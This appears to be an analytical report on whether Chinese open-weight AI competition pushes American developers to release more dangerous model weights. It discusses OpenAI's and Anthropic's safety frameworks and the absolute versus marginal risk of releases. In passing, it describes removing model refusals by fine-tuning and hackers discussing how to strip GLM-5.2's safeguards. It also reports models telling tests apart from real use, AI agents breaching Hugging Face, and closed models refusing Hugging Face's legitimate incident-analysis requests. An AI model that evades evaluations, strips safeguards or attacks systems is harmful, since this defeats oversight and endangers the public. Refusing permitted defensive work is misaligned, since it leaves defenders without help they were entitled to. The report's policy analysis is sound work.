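# Whether Competition with Chinese Open-Weight Models Raises the Danger Level at Which American Developers Release Weights

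## Open weights, danger thresholds and what it means for a threshold to rise

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Since early 2025, most of the strongest ones have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, though OpenAI and Meta have published the weights of other models. Chinese competition gives American developers a commercial and political reason to publish stronger models. People disagree about whether it also leads them to publish more dangerous ones, such as models that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The disagreement is partly about wording, because "the threshold is rising" can mean any of four different changes, one of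 which leaves the threshold itself unchanged.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts them. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access, from using a chat application, to connecting other programs to the model, to fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own examples), to downloading it in full. At every level except the full download, the developer can watch how people use the model, repair it, ban a user or shut it down.

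All of that is gone once the weights are downloaded. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Repairs do not reach old copies either. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a user can keep running an older version after the developer finds a serious flaw in it.

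People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as programs that screen requests and answers, sit outside the model, and a person who runs the model on a private machine can leave them out. Others are inside it, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. These refusals depend on the weights, which further training changes, so an attacker can remove them by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply.

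Bengio and colleagues add that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but they worry about highly motivated attackers. They also list benefits: outside researchers can study the model, poorer organisations can adapt it to languages or trades that its maker ignored, and users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. They think these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how a developer decides that a model is that weak.

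### The levels called High and Critical

Developers respond with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a company sets in advance in a written safety framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the company applies safeguards it specified beforehand if a model tests above the level. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. Under the framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

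For biology and cybersecurity, a model reaches each level when it can do one of the things below. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without a human |
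| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets; or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Find flaws and build zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a human; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |

OpenAI's closed models have already passed three of these four thresholds or come too close to rule that out. ChatGPT Agent was rated High for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model that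 rating.

Neither level forbids selling a model. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer cannot restrict selected features this way once it has published the weights. OpenAI lists three grounds on which it might judge a High model safe from malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests and withstands attempts to bypass this, monitors catch abusers in time, or only trusted people have access. Publishing the weights removes monitoring and restricted access, leaving only the refusals, which attackers can try to remove by retraining the model.

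The release threshold is the highest level of dangerous capability at which a developer will still publish weights. It needs its own term because it can be well below the level at which the same developer will sell access. Judging from how the safeguards work, OpenAI's rules, read strictly, seem to put the threshold just below High unless someone finds a safeguard that survives retraining.

### Absolute and marginal risk

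Suppose that making a dangerous agent takes ten steps, and that a beginner can complete five with a search engine and existing models. A developer wants to release a model that would help the beginner complete six. Absolute risk is the harm the released model could enable, judged against a fixed level, so the developer must ask whether six steps is too many. Marginal risk is the harm the release adds to what the baseline of existing models and other tools already makes possible, which here is one step.

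The two measures give different results when releases follow one another. Suppose the best available model is at five steps, and five developers in turn each publish a model that adds one more. A rule against releasing anything beyond seven steps would stop the third developer, but a rule against adding more than one step would allow all five releases, leaving the beginner with all ten steps. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can each look acceptable and still compound into a large one. The increases add up the same way whichever country they come from, so an American model at nine steps looks nearly harmless once a Chinese model at eight is available.

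Marginal risk is still sensible to ask about, because withholding a six-step model protects very few people if they can already download another six-step model. But Zhang notes that it is often difficult to establish a baseline for measuring it that different analysts share.

OpenAI's High level for biology works in practice as a fixed level. It resembles a marginal test because it measures the help a model gives beyond other tools, but the comparison is with the tools available in 2021, which no later release can change. If the comparison were with today's tools, the same wording would let through a far more capable model, and increasingly capable ones each year.

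### Four changes that people call a rising threshold

The simplest test of whether a developer's release threshold has risen is whether it would have published its newly released model if it had had that model two years earlier. If so, the threshold has not moved, however much better the model is than its predecessors.

Most of what an outside observer sees is models growing more capable under an unchanged threshold. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the contestant has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI figures reported by Axios. Those models are closed, but a company that publishes the strongest weights it can below a fixed threshold will also publish stronger ones each year until it reaches the threshold. The danger to the public may well grow along the way, even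 though the developer's rule has not loosened. Evidence that the threshold had stayed fixed would be a series of releases with rising scores, the same written threshold throughout, and equally strict tests that put each model below it.

A developer can also rewrite the threshold, which is easy to check by comparing dated versions of its framework. The comparison requires care because many revisions leave the threshold unchanged. OpenAI's first framework had four risk levels, and the second dropped Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, regrets the loss of a finer scale for thinking about models but grants that everyone had agreed Medium-risk models were fine to release. Dropping the two levels therefore did not allow the release of any model that the old rules would have held back.

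The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, which comes closer to a real rise in the threshold because a model can no longer fail on persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would instead rely on usage policies and monitoring of its products. These measures do little about a downloaded copy of a model. The revision appeared three months after DeepSeek's R1, but timing alone is weak evidence that Chinese competition motivated it. A mention of that competition in OpenAI's stated reasons or internal records would be stronger evidence.

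The definition of Critical for cybersecurity, by contrast, has barely changed. On 7 August 2026, after sixteen months of Chinese releases, OpenAI restated it in nearly the same words it had used in April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework may still change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a revision was under way that August, prompted by Astra's approach to the Critical level and a security breach. Whether the revision changes any level will not be clear until the new text is available.

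A subtler change is for a developer to keep its written level but stop applying it, and instead publish any model that adds little danger beyond that of models its rivals have published. The evidence would be a release document in which the developer concedes that a model has reached the fixed level, or declines to say whether it has, and defends publication by pointing to comparable models elsewhere. Comparison with rivals' models raises the threshold only if it overrides the fixed level. A developer that requires a model both to fall below High and to add little to the baseline is stricter than one that requires only the first.

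OpenAI has written a limited version of this into its framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it, the company may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause covers only safeguards, not the definitions of High and Critical. This distinction matters little for open weights, because missing safeguards are the main reason to withhold a High model's weights. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce adjustments, there should be a public record of any threshold raised this way.

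Finally, the threshold can stay the same in wording and in use while the testing gets worse. A developer that doesn't look hard for a dangerous ability will seldom find one, so its models will pass. OpenAI says that its tests should approximate what an attacker could extract, including by fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release the weights, and it lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Signs of weaker testing would include a report that shows no tests of a fine-tuned version, less testing time or no outside testers, or the lack of any report. A more damaging sign would be outsiders later finding a High capability in weights that the developer had declared safe, though an honest mistake would look the same.

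Testing can also become less reliable without anyone deciding to weaken it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

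The release threshold stays the same if a developer's models become more capable but remain below it. The developer raises the threshold explicitly by rewriting it, and raises it in practice by judging its models against rivals' or by testing less. Those last two changes leave the published levels the same, so someone who read only the framework would miss them.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

The competition that might raise the danger threshold is recent. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. By August Alibaba's Qwen was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. That same month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December, scored above GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks,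 and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, led at searching and browsing the web.

Z.ai followed in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, and on 16 July Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which the Hindustan Times judged only slightly less capable than the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot then released K3's 2.8 trillion weights for public download. Estimates of the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one could already do, range from some months to about a year. These estimates are based on general benchmarks and don't measure how close the Chinese models are to the High or Critical thresholds.

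Chinese companies have their own reasons to release weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, and GZERO Media says open release lets developers around the world improve a model at no cost to its maker. Sharma thinks this is particularly useful to a company "trying to catch or displace an incumbent."

On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, use of the top Chinese developers' models roughly equalled use of the top American ones in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. In June American use rose by two-thirds and Chinese use tripled, which brought the Chinese share to nearly two-thirds of the combined total. These figures count tokens, the fragments of text in which the industry measures output, and are a poor guide to spending because prices differ widely. In one set of tests, DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04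 per task, compared with $0.95 for K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable.

One marketplace's data also leave out what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and the open-weight models that companies run on other clouds or their own servers, so the true split could differ substantially in either direction. Some of the demand also had little to do with quality or price. Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the American government tried to restrict it to American citizens, and companies that had depended on it looked for models that nobody could switch off. Governments may still reduce the supply of such models. The White House was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Chinese AI developers in July, while Beijing was said to be studying limits on foreign downloads of its companies' weights.

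## The view that competition raises the release threshold

People who hold this view expect Chinese developers to keep publishing better weights and American developers to keep matching them, until matching them requires publishing a model the Americans would once have held back. A company might knowingly accept more danger to keep its users. The threshold could also rise without anyone deciding to raise it, if companies judge each new model's danger only by comparing it with models already available.

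### Matching the best open model

The commercial argument has five steps:

1. Users who want open weights choose the most capable model they can download.
2. A developer that wants those users therefore has to match the most capable rival.
3. The most capable Chinese model keeps improving.
4. Beyond some point, no model can match it without having dangerous capabilities.
5. A developer that reaches this point must either leave the market for open models or publish something more dangerous than it was willing to publish before.

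The argument applies even if no company is reckless. Every company could sincerely prefer that nobody publish dangerous weights and still conclude that withholding its own would only send its users to a competitor.

The claim about users is partly right. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, examined the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. In July 2025, five of the ten were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so users do take up new models quickly. But some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others, and the maker of one small model seemed to care mainly about balancing cost and performance. Someone who needs a model to sort invoices on an office computer has no use for the most capable one. The pressure to match the leader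 is probably strongest for difficult work such as programming, and an American developer could keep many other users with a cheap model that is good enough.

A developer's need to match the leading open model also depends on what it gains from releasing open models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Anthropic competes without publishing its models' weights, so neither needs the best open model to stay in business. A company that had built its reputation on having the best open model would be under more pressure to match the leader.

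The claim that Chinese models keep improving has better support. Özcan and colleagues write that in early 2025 DeepSeek published a model comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead within months, and DeepSeek then nearly caught up with an update to R1. They cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

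However, Chinese developers do not always publish the weights of a better model immediately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account is partly Z.ai's own, and it describes a delay rather than a refusal to publish. Still, it suggests that an American developer cannot assume that every Chinese model will be available to everyone immediately.

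The argument's most questionable assumption is that matching a rival requires dangerous capabilities. If a developer could release a model that matched the best Chinese one in everything except biological weapons capability, few customers would notice the difference. Hacking ability is harder to separate from useful skills, because finding flaws in programs is part of ordinary software development. The argument therefore looks stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

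A developer at its limit also has options between publishing the model and leaving the market. It can publish a weaker model that costs less to run, or give the stronger one only to vetted users. For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues recommend staged release, access for vetted researchers or access for particular uses. These options would keep some users. But most of these options would offer little to a customer who wanted open weights to run a model privately, so that nobody could watch or cut off its use, and that customer might still go to the rival.

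Leading companies sometimes delay releases for safety despite competition. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays," according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These decisions suggest that competition does not force developers to release. They are weaker evidence about open weights, because both companies were holding back closed models and did so after AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A developer trying to catch up with a Chinese leader in open models might behave differently.

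A developer that keeps its old limit and leaves the open-weight market has not raised its release threshold. The commercial argument therefore predicts a higher threshold only for developers that value their place in that market more than their limit.

### How small steps add up

A threshold can also rise without any company deciding to accept more danger. Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale and the best open-weight model is at 60. Every developer follows the same rule, which allows a release to be at most 3 points above the best open model already available, and each release adds the full 3 points. After *n* releases, the best open model is at 60 + 3*n*, so the fourteenth release passes 100 even though the rule has not changed.

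| Release | Level reached | Adds at most 3 points? | Also at or below a fixed cap of 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| 10th | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| 11th | 93 | Yes | No |
| 13th | 99 | Yes | No |
| 14th | 102 | Yes | No |

The fourteenth release is past the danger point, even though every release passed the test. If the developers had also agreed on a cap of 90, they would not have made the eleventh release, and the best open model would have stayed at 90.

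A stricter version of the same rule only postpones the problem, because it limits the size of each step but not how often developers take one. With an allowance of 1.5 points, it takes 27 releases to pass 100, instead of 14. That helps if developers keep releasing at the same pace. But 14 releases at three-month intervals take three and a half years, and 27 releases at six-week intervals take slightly less.

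The rule also gives the least careful developer a lot of influence. Suppose that five releases have brought the best open model to 75, and that a Chinese company which follows no rule then publishes a model at 95. An American model at 98 now passes the test, though it would have failed by 20 points a week earlier. The commercial argument and the argument about small steps both apply here, because the Chinese release gives the American company a reason to publish a stronger model and also makes that model look acceptable.

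Measurement errors make the problem worse. If each release adds 5 points but testers detect only 3, the eighth release already reaches 100. Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so a developer today would struggle to show that its model added 3 points rather than 5. Real dangers also don't fit on a single scale, because a model may add almost no danger in biology but a lot in hacking.

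The simplest repair is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers kept measuring against the original 60 and allowed a total addition of 30 points, their rule would be the same as a cap of 90. This is why the dates in capability definitions matter so much. A Chinese release in 2026 does not change a comparison with an earlier year's technology. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

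OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity has no such date. One requirement is that the model removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking, and a developer could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a Chinese open model has removed it. That reading would be strained, because OpenAI's examples of what such a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, don't depend on what other models can do. Adding a date would still rule it out.

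Tse and colleagues repeat the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases accumulate, and they recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. But another of their recommendations has the same weakness as the 3-point rule. They want the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for models that equal them, and lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below them. Because closed models keep improving, a model with a given level of dangerous ability can move from the strictest treatment to the lightest without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues also set fixed red lines that no release may cross, but a developer that uses simplified evaluation is less likely to notice when a model crosses one.

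A threshold can also rise for good reasons. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the example, if better defences raised the level at which danger begins from 100 to 110, developers could raise their cap by 10 points without leaving the public worse off. A developer would need evidence about the defences to justify this. A rival's release doesn't provide that evidence, because it only means that more people now have the capability.

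In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article in the online publication Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raised a similar objection to OpenAI's defence of gpt-oss, which relied partly on a comparison with existing models. They granted that the approach may seem sensible but called its basis a "moving target." In the example, this target is the 60, which rises to 63 after one release and 90 after ten. They also objected that OpenAI had relied on its own internal rules without outside oversight. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models regardless of who publishes them. Their criticism of the moving target is strongest against a developer that relies only on the comparison, because a fixed limit could stop the eleventh release.

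### What the written rules allow when a rival goes first

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the adjustment and judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back this up.

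For a closed model, the duty to stay more protective than the rival is a real constraint. OpenAI can monitor and ban users, and it could do less of both and still do more than a company that had published its weights. For open weights, the duty requires much less. If attackers can strip a Chinese model's refusals by fine-tuning it, an American model whose refusals take slightly longer to strip is technically more protective, even though a little more work would leave it equally unprotected.

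The condition about overall risk concerns how much risk an adjustment adds, but the clause gives no date from which to measure the increase. OpenAI could count all increases since 2025, which would make the condition strict. It could also measure each adjustment against the risk on the day it is made, which could let many adjustments pass one after another even if their combined increase would fail the stricter test. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is the most useful safeguard here, because outsiders can check it without measuring risk.

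OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The committee considers the model's capabilities, the possible harms, the safeguards themselves and the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI has no separate duty to announce that it has considered this baseline risk. A Chinese release could therefore make the committee more willing to accept a given set of safeguards even if OpenAI never invoked the formal clause. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so the comparison might still appear there.

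Both provisions can apply to published weights, because OpenAI treats releasing weights as deployment. The framework also partly protects against a moving baseline. OpenAI tracks a type of danger only if people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools (again, for example, those available in 2021). The existence of a Chinese frontier model therefore doesn't allow OpenAI to stop tracking biological weapons as an old risk.

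Since August 2026 OpenAI has been tightening its practices. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. On 1 September, it was still using the framework to rate Astra. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. The changes it described in August concern monitoring, security and the behaviour of models during training. They make OpenAI's internal rules stricter but don't address what it may do when a rival publishes weights.

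Anthropic has made a much larger change, and it openly gave competition as a reason. Under its first policy, of September 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But according to a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own added risk would then be small.

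Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The footnote had already made the earlier policy partly conditional, so a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* overstated the change by calling the move from an unconditional policy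 to a conditional one "of course massive." But Anthropic did turn an exception into the general basis of its policy, which makes its promise weakest when other companies are careless and the public most needs it.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It allows Anthropic to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, and to justify this partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic must then publish a risk report that compares its models and protections with those of competitors and explains how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Otherwise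 the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic therefore has to disclose more than OpenAI and get more senior approval, but in this situation it does not have to show that it remains more protective than its rivals.

Anthropic has also made promises about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and these depend on how close its competitors are. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead." If all the competitors at that level have strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed those protections. Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak protections is close behind, which is the situation in the argument about Chinese competition. Anthropic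 says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026).

These provisions concern development and deployment, and weights appear in Anthropic's policy only as something to protect from theft and tampering. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep screening requests and answers and to control who may use the model without that screening, but neither safeguard works on a downloaded copy. Anthropic also recommends that developers show that small teams could not do much more harm by stealing such a model's weights. Showing this would be pointless if the developer then released the weights.

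Anthropic's change is therefore good evidence that competition can lead an American developer to weaken a written safety promise, but it is poor evidence about open weights. Anthropic wrote about competing AI developers in general, not Chinese ones in particular. Its main reason also applies poorly to releasing weights, because a company that stops training may lose the ability to study the most capable models, while a company that withholds weights can still train, sell and study them.

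Written clauses matter less if a developer doesn't show how it applies them. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Outsiders could not tell from the framework whether Meta had compared those models with DeepSeek's, or whether any such comparison had made a difference.

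### If the rival's model is available anyway

The main reply to this view is that releasing a model equal to a Chinese one does little harm. If attackers can already download the Chinese model, an American company that withholds its own protects almost nobody and loses its users. People who make this reply can accept that American developers now publish models they would once have held back, but they deny that this puts the public in more danger.

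Part of this view is plainly correct. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Suppose that 100 people want to use an open model for an attack, and that an available Chinese model would work just as well for 95 of them as a planned American one. Withholding the American model would then stop at most five of them. Tse and colleagues agree that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

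The reply depends on the Chinese model being "cheap and accessible", because two models can get the same test scores and differ greatly in how many people can use them. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the risk from such models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. If only 40 of the 100 could run a Chinese model the size of Kimi K3, and all 100 could run an equally capable American model on a single machine, withholding the American model would stop up to 60 of them. A model that equals its rival in general ability may also be better at one dangerous task. The reply therefore holds only if the Chinese model is as good as the American one for the attack in question and as easy to obtain, run and strip of its safeguards.

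The rival Chinese model also has to be available already. A developer that expects a Chinese model in six months, and publishes its own now, gives attackers six months they would not otherwise have had. People who need to prepare defences lose the same six months. The forecast could also be wrong, since Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 and Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign downloads. A developer that relies on this reply should be able to name the rival model and show that people can download it.

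The reply fails most seriously if American releases speed up Chinese development. Suppose the best Chinese open model is at 80 on the earlier scale, and Chinese developers would reach 90 in twelve months. An American developer then releases a different model that is also at 80. It adds no danger on the day of release, so it passes any marginal test. But Chinese engineers learn from the weights and reach 90 in eight months. The American release has brought the more dangerous model forward by four months, which a test that compares only current models could not have detected.

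The size of this effect is hard to judge. Tse and colleagues count it as a benefit of open weights that other developers can build on them with less computing power, money and time, but rival companies can do the same. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a prohibition in Meta's licence. If true, this would show that American weights reach Chinese institutions that the developer wanted to exclude, but not that they speed up the training of Chinese models. Özcan and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss. Neither company is likely to have learned much from gpt-oss in so short a time, so those models would most likely have appeared anyway.

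Rivals can also speed each other up through the market, without copying anything. If users choose the best open model, an American model that matches the Chinese leader takes users away from it, and the Chinese developer has to publish something better to win them back. Anyone who believes that competition forces American developers to publish more dangerous models therefore has reason to expect the same effect on Chinese developers. That belief is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese developers will publish the same models whatever the Americans do. The claim is more plausible for a Chinese model that people can already download than for the next one, which its developer may still decide to delay, restrict or bring forward.

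## The view that American open models should match the best Chinese ones

Other people think the United States needs its developers to release open-weight models as good as the best Chinese ones, and that this would make the world safer, or at least no more dangerous. Much of their case is about prices, startups and American influence. The part about dangerous capabilities depends on who would use the models, who would defend against attacks, what a biological weapon requires, and how the United States bargains with China.

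### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, eight days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter and that 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed it by 2 August. The later list of signatories also includes Amazon, Google, AMD and Intel, but not Anthropic.

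Most of these companies would gain from strong free models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, so a free model gives their customers something to run. Perplexity and Replit build products on models and pay less when models are cheap. Arcee AI, Reflection and Mistral publish weights themselves. Companies on the other side also have money at stake, so motives don't help much in judging which side is right. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many people at the closed laboratories sincerely hold their views about safety, but that cheap rivals leave OpenAI and Anthropic "definitely vulnerable."

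The signatories ask for more computing power for startups, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they name no capability that should keep a model's weights private, and they never mention China. A company could therefore sign whether it refuses to publish any model rated High or has no limit on what it publishes.

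In *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Brookings expects people around the world to adopt American open models if they are at least as good as the best Chinese ones.

### Whether American models would displace less guarded ones

That expectation matters for safety if the models people would otherwise use are more dangerous. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that they are. He warns that if America leaves the open market, China may spread more dangerous models throughout the world, where malicious people can download them. He doesn't think closed American models can replace open ones, because many customers want the low prices and control that open models offer.

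*Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, makes a similar point about restrictions. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the American government's restrictions took Anthropic's Fable offline. R Street expects every such restriction to send users to whatever other models are available, and those are increasingly Chinese.

One objection to this view is that attackers don't choose models the way companies do. Suppose 1,000 companies and ten hackers use a Chinese model, and a better-guarded American one appears. If 900 of the companies switch, the American developer has won the market, but the ten hackers can keep using the Chinese model. Hackers already seem to choose with care. R Street itself reports that people on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip GLM-5.2's safety controls within weeks of its release. Ding and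 Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Replacing Chinese models with American ones could still reduce some harm. A person who misuses a model on impulse probably uses whichever one is at hand, and a company that lets a model act on its systems is exposed to that model's flaws even if nobody intends harm. But developers wrote their capability thresholds to address determined attackers, who belong to neither group.

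Hedlin's better reply is that America could influence how Chinese models are built. He thinks American researchers are better placed to work out how to remove dangerous abilities from open models and build guardrails that users can't easily strip out. America could share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If Chinese developers adopted them, new Chinese models would be less useful to attackers. This argument depends on the methods working, and it supports matching less than it seems to, since researchers could also share a method through a paper and a small demonstration model.

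The assumption that Chinese models have weaker safeguards has also become less certain. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. But an American open model that matched K3.1 Pro in general ability, without similar precautions, might be more useful to attackers.

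### Defenders who need a model of their own

The signatories of the July letter also argue that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. They had a recent example from earlier that month, when an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as a system of autonomous AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions.

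To work out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted to use an AI model to read a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but they had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes a Hugging Face post that names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company. They finished the analysis in hours and say it would usually take days.

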